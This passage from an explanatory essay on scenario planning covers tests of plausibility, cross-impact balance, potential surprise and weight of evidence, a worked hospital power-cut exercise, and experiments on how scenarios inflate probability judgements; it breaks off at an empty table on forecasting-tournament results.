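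The weights also depend only on the numbers in a scenario, not on its story. Two of the 2007 scenarios, one about exports and one about the economy's capacity to grow, implied the same growth rate, so Adrian and colleagues had to leave one out. If they had replaced the credit crunch with any other story in which the economy shrank by 0.4 percent, such as an oil shock or an epidemic, the weight would have been the same.

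The hardest part of applying the method to grey swans is choosing the reference. If the reference gives a deep recession almost no chance, a scenario about one will get almost no weight, however well reasoned it is. Adrian and colleagues say that the reference may then be at fault, and advise people who disagree about which reference to use to run the method with each candidate and compare the results. In December 2007, that would have given policymakers two very different weights for a credit crunch, and they would still have had to decide whether to believe the New York Fed or the survey.

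## How to tell a plausible outcome from speculation

Planners who can't estimate an event's probability still have to decide whether to include it in a scenario exercise. Leaving out an event that later happens, so that nobody has prepared for it, usually does far more harm than wasting an afternoon and some goodwill on an impossible one. It therefore makes sense to include events fairly readily and apply stricter standards only when someone proposes to spend money on them.

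### Causes and limits

Goodwin and Wright call an outcome plausible if people can describe the events that would cause it. Their example of an implausible outcome is economic growth of 3,000 percent. An economy that grew this much in a year would produce 31 times as much as the year before, and nobody can say where the workers, machines and energy would come from.

This test excludes made-up numbers, but an inventive person can pass it with an implausible story, such as a chain of events in which Luxembourg conquers France. It can also wrongly exclude events whose causes nobody understands yet. In 1980, chemists knew that certain industrial gases could slowly thin the ozone layer, but they couldn't have explained why a hole would open over Antarctica every spring. Their models left out the reactions responsible, which take place on the surface of ice clouds. British scientists reported the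 hole in 1985.

Planners can also ask whether an outcome would break a known limit. Physical limits are the safest reason to exclude an outcome. Laws, contracts and conventions can look just as firm, but people can change or ignore them. Before 2020, many traders assumed the price of oil could not fall below zero, and some brokers' software could not process a negative price. On 20 April 2020, an American oil contract closed at about −$37 a barrel because traders who held it had nowhere to store the oil. Planners who exclude an outcome because of a rule should write down who could change the rule and how quickly.

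### Whether the parts of a scenario fit together

A scenario can fail because its parts contradict one another, even if each of them is possible. Cross-impact balance is a method for finding such contradictions. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains how it works:

1. Experts list the factors that matter and a few possible states for each one, such as high, medium and low.
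2. For each pair of factors, they judge how strongly each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually on a scale from −3 to +3.
3. For any combination of states, a computer adds up the scores that each state receives from the other factors.
4. The combination is consistent if, for every factor, no other state would have scored higher.

If C_ij(k, l) is the effect of state k of factor i on state l of factor j, and z_i is the state of factor i in the scenario, the last step requires

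Σ_i C_ij(z_i, z_j) ≥ Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l)

for every factor j and every alternative state l.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. In one, Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Helen's agreement adds 3 to the score for Tom agreeing, and Max's disagreement subtracts 2, leaving a score of 1. Indifference scores 0, so an indifferent Tom contradicts the experts' judgements. Only two of the 243 combinations have no such contradiction.

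The method could have helped the mortgage bank whose directors took rising house prices for granted. Suppose they had judged that easy lending adds 2 to the score for rising prices and subtracts 2 from the score for falling prices, that tight lending does the opposite, and that prices affect lending in the same way.

| Combination | Score of the price state | Score of the lending state | Consistent? |
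|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices rise, lending is easy** | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| **Prices fall, lending is tight** | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| **Prices fall, lending is easy** | −2 | −2 | No |
| **Prices rise, lending is tight** | −2 | −2 | No |

If someone had listed falling prices as a possible state, the directors would have found a crash among the consistent scenarios without anyone having to argue for it. But they would have excluded the combination of falling prices and easy lending, which is how the American crash began. Prices in the United States started to fall in 2006, while lenders were still granting loans freely.

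The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify "possible stable futures". Disasters are often unstable periods between two such futures, so a strict consistency test can exclude them. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, extends the method to keep track of these unstable periods. In simulations of a country's move away from fossil fuels, Ross limited how far the factors could adjust to one another in each simulated period and added one unusually strong shock. On average, 43 percent of the simulated periods ended in an inconsistent state, although this share depends heavily on the limit.

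The experts' scores can also be wrong, so Ross replaced each one with a random draw from a range around it and ran the simulation 500 times with random shocks. Simulations with fixed scores almost never ended in high emissions, but 14 of the 500 runs (2.8 percent) did. A planner who trusted the original scores would probably have dismissed this outcome.

The 2.8 percent share depends on Ross's choice to widen the ranges in each successive period, and the scores behind it came from AI systems playing the part of experts. It is therefore not a probability of high emissions in the real world.

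Ross mentions critics who point out that a consistency rule may admit very few scenarios, or none. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which supplied the data for the simulations, warns that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still be hard to justify when read as a story. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* treats consistency and coverage as separate challenges, because storylines without contradictions can still leave out important kinds of future.

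### Precedent and hostile review

A precedent from another place or period shows that an event is possible somewhere, but the same causes may not be present in the case being considered. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 as new offshore oil fields came into production, but that doesn't make such growth plausible for Britain. Requiring a precedent would also rule out anything that happens for the first time, such as the use of an atomic bomb in 1945.

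Goodwin and Wright cite two studies, one of sales promotions and one of conflicts, in which people forecast better after systematically comparing a case with similar ones. But they warn that people's choice of cases depends on what they already believe about causes. A precedent is good evidence that an outcome is plausible, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it.

Planners can also ask a critic who knows the subject to attack each scenario, since such a critic will often find a faulty step that the scenario's writers missed. But critics from the same organisation may share its blind spots. The mortgage bank's directors, for example, would probably have dismissed the idea of a fall in house prices. It helps to require critics to name the obstacle that makes an outcome impossible, rather than just call it far-fetched, and to keep the outcome if they can't name one.

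None of these tests helps with an outcome that nobody has proposed, so planners should assume that their list is incomplete.

### Potential surprise

In the 1940s and 1950s, the British economist George Shackle developed a measure of plausibility that doesn't use probabilities. People rate how surprised they would be if an outcome happened while they still saw the world as they do today. A score of zero means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the highest score means complete astonishment. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that this measure could give scenario planners the theory they lack.

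Shackle rejected probabilities partly because they require repeated trials. Some decisions, which he called crucial, change the situation so much that nobody can face them again. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to reduce its refining capacity in the 1970s, since the company could not keep closing and reopening refineries to find out how often this was profitable. Shell's planners also had a practical reason to avoid probabilities. They found that people lost interest in examining a dangerous future once it was given a low probability.

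To choose between strategies, a decision-maker looks for the gain and the loss that stand out most under each one, given their size and how surprising they would be. An unsurprising moderate loss may stand out more than an enormous one that would be very surprising. The decision-maker then picks the strategy with the most attractive balance of gain and loss.

This measure is weak because surprise depends on what people believe now. A fall in house prices would have astonished the mortgage bank's directors, so they would have given it a high score and ignored it. Shackle's answer was to stay sceptical and keep looking for new reasons why an outcome might or might not happen. This search has no end, because every obstacle has obstacles of its own. Still, it is useful to ask what would prevent an outcome. If asked this about a fall in house prices, the directors could have answered that prices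 had risen for 15 years, and someone might have noticed that past rises don't prevent a fall.

### The weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes proposed another measure in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but on his simplest definition any relevant evidence adds weight. Scottish courts long recognised a similar difference. Juries could return a verdict of "not proven" instead of "not guilty", and often did so when they suspected the accused but had too little evidence.

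*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) interprets weight as the completeness of the evidence, meaning how much people know compared with how much they would need to know. It borrows an example in which Miss Julie considers betting on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She would give each player a 50 percent chance in all three matches, but many people in her position would bet only on the first.

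Derbyshire and colleagues want scenario planners to use this measure when they rank factors by uncertainty. For each factor, planners sort the evidence into three classes. The first is conclusive evidence, such as past inflation figures if the factor is the Bank of England's interest rate in five years. The second is known gaps, such as inflation five years from now, where planners can list the possible values but can't tell which one will occur. The third is forces that nobody has imagined yet. The weight is lower when the second and third classes are larger relative to the first. Planners then build four scenarios from the two important factors with the lowest weight, which are the ones they understand least.

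People can sometimes make rough comparisons of the size of the third class. There is more room for surprises in a new kind of business than in an old one, and over twenty years than over one. The ranking of factors can still be ambiguous, because one factor may have more conclusive evidence than another but also more room for surprises. Derbyshire and colleagues leave the group to settle such cases by discussion. They illustrate the method with an invented mining company but don't test whether groups using it choose better factors.

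After 15 years of rising prices, the mortgage bank's directors might have thought their evidence was nearly complete, and they could have left house prices out again. But they would also have had to list what they didn't know, such as how people with interest-only mortgages would behave if prices fell. Such a gap shows that they had weaker grounds for excluding a crash than they thought, though not that a crash was likely.

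### Do these measures hide a probability?

Many statisticians would say that judgments about how surprising an outcome would be imply probabilities. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the view that people reveal probabilities through their choices. A planner who would be astonished by one outcome but not by another will prefer to bet on the second. From enough such choices, an observer can work out the probabilities the planner acts on, even if the planner refuses to state any.

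Shackle's supporters reply that adding an outcome to the list lowers the probabilities of the others but needn't change how surprising they would be. Suppose that a planner gives three outcomes chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10 percent. The first three chances must now fall, for example to 45, 27 and 18 percent, because the total can't exceed 100. But if none of the first three outcomes would surprise the planner, adding a fourth doesn't change that, and all four can have a surprise score of zero.

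A forecaster could avoid this by reserving 10 percent of the probability from the start for everything not yet on the list. Shackle thought a forecaster who does this only admits that the list is incomplete. The fault-tree experiment also suggests that people would make the reserve too small, since its participants gave the missing branches far too little probability.

The tennis matches answer the objection to Keynes's measure, because Miss Julie's probability is the same in all three and so can't explain why she is more willing to bet on the first. But a statistician can restate the objection using two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. The chance of drawing red starts at 50 percent for both. Suppose someone draws ten balls from each urn, putting each one back before the next draw, and all of them are red. The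 chance of red on the next draw is still 50 percent for the first urn, but it rises to about 92 percent for the second if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

Probability theory can therefore express low weight as a readiness to change one's estimate. This works well when people can list the possibilities, as with the 101 mixtures in the urn, but not for forces that nobody has imagined, which are the third class of evidence.

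So neither measure is equivalent to a probability. But surprise scores don't help much in dividing a budget, because twenty outcomes may all score zero. People who spend money on one danger and not on another have in effect judged how likely each is, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers pointed out in their dispute with Taleb.

### Why detail misleads

Stories often become more convincing as their authors add detail, because each new step explains how the next could come about. But every added step makes the whole story less probable. Suppose that a scenario consists of five events in a row, and that each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

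0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent, although each step is more likely than not. A shorter story with only the first two steps has a 36 percent chance, but the longer one may feel likelier. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy and have demonstrated it in experiments.

Engineers can make a similar mistake. Goodwin and Wright describe a system with 100 parts, each of which has a 90 percent chance of working perfectly. People who focus on the 90 percent will expect the system to work, but if the parts are independent, the chance that all 100 work perfectly is about 1 in 38,000.

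Shackle's theory of potential surprise doesn't prevent this mistake. In it, a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step, given the steps before it. If none of the five events would surprise anyone, the chain has a surprise score of zero, and so would a chain of fifty such events.

Planners shouldn't dismiss an outcome just because one story about it is improbable, since other chains of events may lead to the same result. If five independent chains each have an 8 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about one in three. A single chain is enough to show that an outcome is plausible, but planners need to consider all the important ones to estimate its probability.

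For rare events, Goodwin and Wright recommend an event tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to the outcome. People find it hard to tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, but the earlier events in a tree are often common enough for planners to have data on them. Planners estimate the chance of each event, given the ones before it, then multiply these estimates.

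### An exercise on ten days without power

Suppose that a hospital group asks what could leave its largest hospital without power for ten days. The hospital stands near a river and has diesel generators in its basement, with enough fuel for four days. The staff work backwards from the power cut and propose six causes:

| Proposed cause | First decision |
|---|---|
| **An ice storm brings down power lines and blocks fuel deliveries** | Admit. An ice storm in 1998 left parts of Quebec without power for weeks. |
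| **A flood reaches the local substation and the basement** | Admit. Flooding from Hurricane Sandy knocked out backup power at hospitals in New York in 2012. |
| **A fire destroys the main switchboard** | Admit. Power from the grid and from the generators passes through it. |
| **Hackers shut down the regional grid** | Admit. The 2015 attack in Ukraine lasted only hours, but no known limit rules out a longer one. |
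| **All the generators break down during a power cut** | Exclude. Nobody can say why they would all fail at once. |
| **A new law bans diesel generators overnight** | Exclude. Lawmakers would almost certainly exempt hospitals or give them time to comply. |

The group then asks its facilities manager to look for flaws in the list. The manager points out that the electricity company reconnects hospitals first, usually within two days. The hospital has fuel for four days, so this is a good objection to the ice storm and the cyberattack. The group keeps both on a reserve list, because a bad enough storm could delay even urgent repairs. The objection doesn't apply to the switchboard, which belongs to the hospital, and it is weak in the case of a flooded substation, which may take weeks to rebuild.

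An engineer then points out that all the generators use diesel from the same tank, so one delivery of contaminated fuel could stop them all. The group now has a causal path for one of the causes it had excluded, so it admits the outcome. This is a reason to record excluded outcomes and why they were excluded, so that people can return to them when they learn more.

The first version of the flood story also contains a contradiction. In it, ambulances take patients to the group's second hospital, 5 kilometres downstream, but the same flood would probably have closed the road and might have reached that hospital too. The group rewrites the story so that patients move to higher ground.

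Next, the group asks people how surprised they would be. The engineers say a switchboard fire wouldn't surprise them at all. The finance director would be astonished, but only because of a belief that the generators have their own wiring. The group also has more evidence about some causes than others. It has decades of river measurements, but nobody knows what condition the switchboard is in or how long a replacement would take. An inspection and a call to the manufacturer would provide much of the missing information at little cost.

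The group also chooses signposts. For each one, it decides who will watch for it and what they will do:

| Scenario | Signpost | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Flood** | The forecast river level is within a metre of the top of the flood wall | Move patients who depend on machines |
| **Switchboard fire** | A yearly test finds overheating, or the manufacturer stops making spare parts | Order a replacement |
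| **Contaminated fuel** | A monthly sample contains water | Clean the tank and buy fuel from another supplier |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. A flood forecast two days ahead gives the hospital time to move patients but not to move its generators out of the basement. Moving the generators requires an earlier signpost, such as a change to the official flood map. News of cyberattacks would be a poor signpost, because it appears nearly every week and is weak evidence about the hospital's own grid. A switchboard can catch fire without warning, so a year without trouble doesn't mean that it is safe.

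Finally, the group considers buying protection. It could keep spare generators on high ground, with their own fuel and a cable that bypasses the main switchboard. This would cost $0.5 million a year. A ten-day power cut would cost $250 million, and the spare generators would prevent 80 percent of that, so the avoidable loss is $200 million. The annual chance at which the protection just pays for itself, or break-even probability, is

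0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 = 0.25 percent

The group therefore needs to know only whether the chance of such a power cut is above or below 0.25 percent (1 in 400) a year, not the precise probability. Over 30 years, this threshold is about 7 percent, which may be easier to picture. It applies to all the causes that the spare generators would protect against, so the group should add up their chances before comparing the total with the threshold.

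The group uses an event tree for the flood. It estimates a 1 percent chance each year that the river will rise above the flood wall. If that happens, there is a 50 percent chance that the substation floods, then an 80 percent chance that the basement generators fail, and then a 30 percent chance that the power stays off for ten days. The result is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0012 = 0.12 percent

In an ordinary power cut, the generators might have only a 5 percent chance of failing. If the group had used that figure instead of 80 percent, it would have estimated the risk at one sixteenth of its real size, because it would have ignored that one flood can stop both the grid and the generators.

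The flood contributes 0.12 percentage points of the 0.25 percent annual chance needed to justify the protection. If the group ignores contaminated fuel, which matters only during a power cut, the protection pays for itself when the chance of a long switchboard failure is above 0.13 percent a year, or about 1 in 770. The manufacturer may have records that help estimate this chance. If similar switchboards had run for a combined 20,000 years with 40 failures of ten days or more, the chance would be 0.2 percent a year and the group should buy the generators. With only 10 such failures, the chance would be 0.05 percent a year and the generators would cost more than they save on average.

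These estimates contain guesses, and changing one of those guesses could reverse the decision. If the chance of a ten-day power cut after a flood has stopped the generators is 60 percent instead of 30, the flood alone contributes 0.24 percent. If a $200 million loss would bankrupt the group, it may also reasonably pay more than the average saving, as people do when they insure their homes. The estimated cost of a power cut also depends on how the group values its patients' lives.

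Suppose the group could install only the bypass cable before it settles these questions. This would cost $50,000 a year and let the hospital connect rented generators within a few days, avoiding a loss of $100 million. The cable would break even at a yearly probability of 0.05 percent, less than half the estimated risk from the flood alone. The group can therefore install the cable now and decide about its own generators after the inspection.

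## What scenarios do to people's judgement

Taleb complains that people overestimate the likelihood of any scenario they discuss and neglect the rest. Scenario planners hope that an exercise will lead people to take a neglected event about as seriously as it deserves. Both could be right, because raising someone's estimate of an event's likelihood improves the estimate if it was far too low but makes it worse if it was about right. Psychologists have tested how scenarios affect people's probability estimates, confidence and choices since the 1970s, with conflicting results.

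### Imagining an election result

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

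Imagining an outcome was enough to change students' expectations. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Scenario planners, by contrast, put much of their effort into explaining how one event leads to another.

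The experiments show that imagining an event can shift people's judgement even when it teaches them nothing new. They provide little evidence about neglect, because nobody in 1976 had overlooked the possibility that Carter or Ford would win.

### When a cause makes its effect seem likelier

Professional forecasters are also susceptible. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both things would happen: the Soviet Union would invade Poland, and the two countries would suspend relations.

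Adding the invasion can only make the story less probable, yet the forecasters who read the longer version gave an average estimate more than three times as high. The same thing happened with a question about oil, and when 245 Canadian students answered a set of questions that included one about a flood. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

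| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspension of relations** | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| **30 percent fall in American oil use** | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall in use | 0.36% |
| **Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people** | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

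Tversky and Kahneman think that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause happened than how likely the two are to happen together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second.

Different people answered the two versions, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. A more charitable explanation is that those who read about Poland learned of a path to a crisis that the others may not have considered, and reasonably gave higher estimates. If so, the 0.14 percent estimate was too low because forecasters had neglected that path, and the scenario partly corrected for this. The experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

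But people make the mistake even when they see both statements side by side, so a useful reminder can't fully explain it. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58 percent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 percent made the mistake. The link between age and heart attacks had made the combination seem more likely.

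Rewording the question can prevent much of this. When students estimated percentages for the same health survey, 65 percent of them gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. That share fell to 31 percent when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 percent when they were instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. With both changes, it was 11 percent. Planners could likewise ask in how many of 10,000 similar years an event would happen, though nobody in these experiments estimated anything so rare.

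Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate its probability. Besides inflating estimates, scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A careful plan can fail in many unlikely ways, none of which makes a good story, so people who rely on scenarios may underestimate the chance of failure. A scenario exercise could therefore lead people to neglect some events even as it draws their attention to others.

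### What happens when people split an outcome into parts

In the fault-tree experiment, people underestimated car faults that had no branch of their own. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

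s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases its total support. Suppose "a long power cut" has a support of 1 and "no long power cut" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of a long power cut is 10 percent. If the first description becomes "a long power cut caused by a flood, a fire or hackers", and each cause has a support of 0.7, the total rises to 2.1 and the probability to 19 percent. Unpacking the alternative usually lowers the probability. If listing reasons why the power would stay on raises the support for that outcome from 9 to 14, the probability of a long power cut falls from 10 to about 7 percent.

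A scenario exercise is largely a way to unpack the future into specific possibilities, which can change experts' probability estimates. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diseases. "None of the above" received 50 percent on the short list, while the three added diseases and "none of the above" together received 69 percent on the long list. The average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent on the short list to 16 percent on the long one.

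The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked. If so, unpacking helped them. But in another test, Redelmeier and colleagues found inflation where there was nothing to remember. They told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
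|---|---|
| **Dies in hospital** | 14% |
| **Leaves hospital but dies within a year** | 26% |
| **Lives for between one and ten years** | 55% |
| **Lives for more than ten years** | 69% |
| **Total** | 164% |

The man will have exactly one of these outcomes, so the estimates should add up to 100 percent, but all four averages were higher than the frequencies in published studies. The physicians can't have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, but they gave too much weight to whichever period the question mentioned. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his stay in hospital or die during it, their average estimates were 78 percent for survival and 21 percent for death, which add up to 99. People seem to exaggerate the probability of an outcome only when its alternatives remain lumped together.

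The dispute over scenarios centres on two effects. A scenario exercise can correct neglect by reminding people of something they had overlooked, and at the same time distort their judgement by drawing their attention to something they already knew. If people give an event a higher probability afterwards, that doesn't show which effect caused the increase.

Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache, and reminded them that many diagnoses were possible. Of the students given only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 percent of those given sinusitis and four more serious conditions.

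### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock found the best-known evidence against scenarios while working on his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked political experts to imagine different futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which might have broken up if Quebec had left. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts in the Canadian exercise first estimated the chances of a few broad outcomes, then considered many narrower ones that combined election and referendum results with economic conditions and the level of hostility between the two sides.

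The experts' first estimates added up to 100 percent, as they should, but their estimates for the detailed outcomes added up to 158 percent on average. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote about the book on Econlib (2006), the exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

Tetlock divided his experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big theory, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them more. Their estimates added up to 209 percent, and the foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an article on the blog Overcoming Bias, recounts that foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, while hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories, so their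 accuracy hardly changed.

This is a problem for scenario planners, who look for open-minded people with specialist knowledge. Such people can probably think of more ways for each story to come true.

An obvious remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100 percent afterwards. Tetlock's experts did this, but Collins notes that the foxes' adjusted forecasts were still no better than the hedgehogs'. A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that an expert gives Canada a 90 percent chance of staying together and a 10 percent chance of breaking up. The expert then considers four ways it could break up and gives each one 8 percent, or 32 percent in all. If "stays together" remains at 90 percent, the total is 122 percent. Scaling it back to 100 gives

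32 / 122 ≈ 26 percent

for a break-up. The total is now correct, but the chance of a break-up is still more than two and a half times the original estimate. Scaling can't remove the inflation if people have unpacked one side and left the other whole. If the expert had also imagined four ways for Canada to stay together and given each one 45 percent, the total would have been 212 percent, but scaling would have reduced the chance of a break-up to 15 percent.

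Tetlock's result is strong evidence that scenarios can make people's probabilities incoherent, since the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to 209 percent. It is weaker evidence that the inflated estimates were wrong. Canada held together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in the 1995 referendum by little more than one percentage point. If a few more had voted for it, the experts' raised estimates might have seemed right. Quebec is also a poor test of how scenarios affect the neglect of events, because specialists on Canada had been thinking about it for years.

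### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Some experiments measure the range of values that people consider likely, instead of the probability of a single event. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) argues that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People normally make their ranges too narrow because they are overconfident. A scenario makes an extreme value seem more believable than it should, which widens the range.

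Business students in Schoemaker's experiments forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. This could matter a great deal for rare events, because a modestly wider range can make a possibility that a manager would have dismissed worth discussing. Suppose that a manager's forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. A result at least 30 units below the forecast then has a 0.13 percent chance. If the manager widens the standard deviation to 15, the chance rises to 2.3 percent, about 17 times as high.

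However, Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they were thinking about the question a second time. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group, and found the opposite effect. Psychology students predicted quantities such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their predictions than those who read none. Schoemaker's business students knew their subjects better, which may also explain some of the difference between the two results.

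A more recent experiment suggests that the wording of the exercise matters. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) simulated an exercise in intuitive logics. Participants chose values to represent the extreme outcomes of various driving forces, under instructions that used the word "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The plausible values didn't differ significantly from the probable ones, but asking for surprising values did make a difference. Scenario planners often ask for plausible futures to get people to think beyond the probable ones, but this result suggests that participants may not notice the distinction. It doesn't show that the surprising values were more realistic, which would require comparing them with what later happened.

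### Three workshops on freight

Most of these experiments used students or lasted only a few minutes. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues studied real exercises in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). American transport agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts to three one-day workshops to consider which roads, railways and ports would be worth building over the next 30 years.

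A few days before each workshop, the experts recommended for or against the proposed investments, and for the first two workshops they also said how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of organisation. The experts spent the morning discussing their own scenario and judging the investments in it. After lunch they learned about all the scenarios. They answered the original questions at the end of the morning and again at the end of the afternoon.

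At the second workshop, held at a seaport, participants' average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 percent before the exercise to 81.4 percent at the end. About 70 percent of the individual judgements changed, but the rises and falls largely cancelled out.

How the experts' judgements changed after the morning session depended on their scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments that did well in an expert's scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, and of those about investments that did badly, 69 percent became less favourable. The experts were supposed to judge what would be useful over 30 years, whatever the future held. Most had considered only one scenario in depth, assigned by chance, and many of them moved towards its conclusions. This looks like a mild version of what Carroll found, although Phadnis and colleagues present it as a sign that scenarios can influence experts.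 Part of the pattern may be circular, because the same experts voted on which investments did well in their scenario before giving their recommendations.

Experts who were certain beforehand changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent overall. Tetlock's hedgehogs, experts who rely on one big theory, were also slow to change their minds, but someone can be certain of one recommendation without relying on such a theory.

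In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before the exercise, they chose the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, 65 percent of the time. Afterwards they chose it 50 percent of the time, and support for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20 to 34 percent. A preference for flexibility also helps against grey swans.

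These results are encouraging, but the workshops had no control group either, and the experts were not accountable for their advice. Phadnis and colleagues measured experts' confidence in recommendations, not their estimates of how likely events were. An expert's confidence that a port needs a new railway can stay the same after an exercise even if the expert greatly overestimates the probability of the scenario that justifies it.

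### Good and bad news about phones

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested whether presenting an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together keeps people balanced. They gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand for each and decide how many to produce. Some students saw only the sales figures. Others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong language.

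The researchers had generated the sales figures as random variation around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those with mild scenarios and 23.4 for those with strong ones. Ordinary forecasting software missed by 10.7.

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure, accepting the good news and discounting the bad if sales had just been above average. People tend to overreact to the latest figure even without scenarios, and the scenarios made this worse. In the researchers' statistical model, when the last week of a fairly steady series was 10 units above average, the forecast rose by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them.

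Students who read scenarios also made worse production decisions. The best possible plan for the available output would have sold 696 units on average. Plans made without scenarios would have sold 665, those made with mild scenarios 628, and those made with strong scenarios 643. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either, and all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied. Yet the students who read scenarios rated them more than 4 out of 5 for usefulness, which is a reason to be wary of studies that judge an exercise by asking participants whether it helped.

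The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of scenarios, because the figures were random and the stories contained no information about them. Any student who paid attention to a story was bound to do worse. In a real company, news that a supplier was in trouble might be well worth acting on. The students were also forecasting a single week of ordinary sales, whereas planners usually write scenarios about rare events and long periods. The experiment does show that people can be given two opposite scenarios and still use only one.

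### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best-designed test so far comes from the American intelligence tournament that Tetlock's team won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training in the first year. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability course taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and avoid common biases.

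Forecasters with scenario training were significantly more accurate than those without training, and those with probability training were more accurate still. The table shows Brier scores for questions that were open for at least a month, averaged here over people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people who worked in teams. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the simpler formula for a single probability.

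| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
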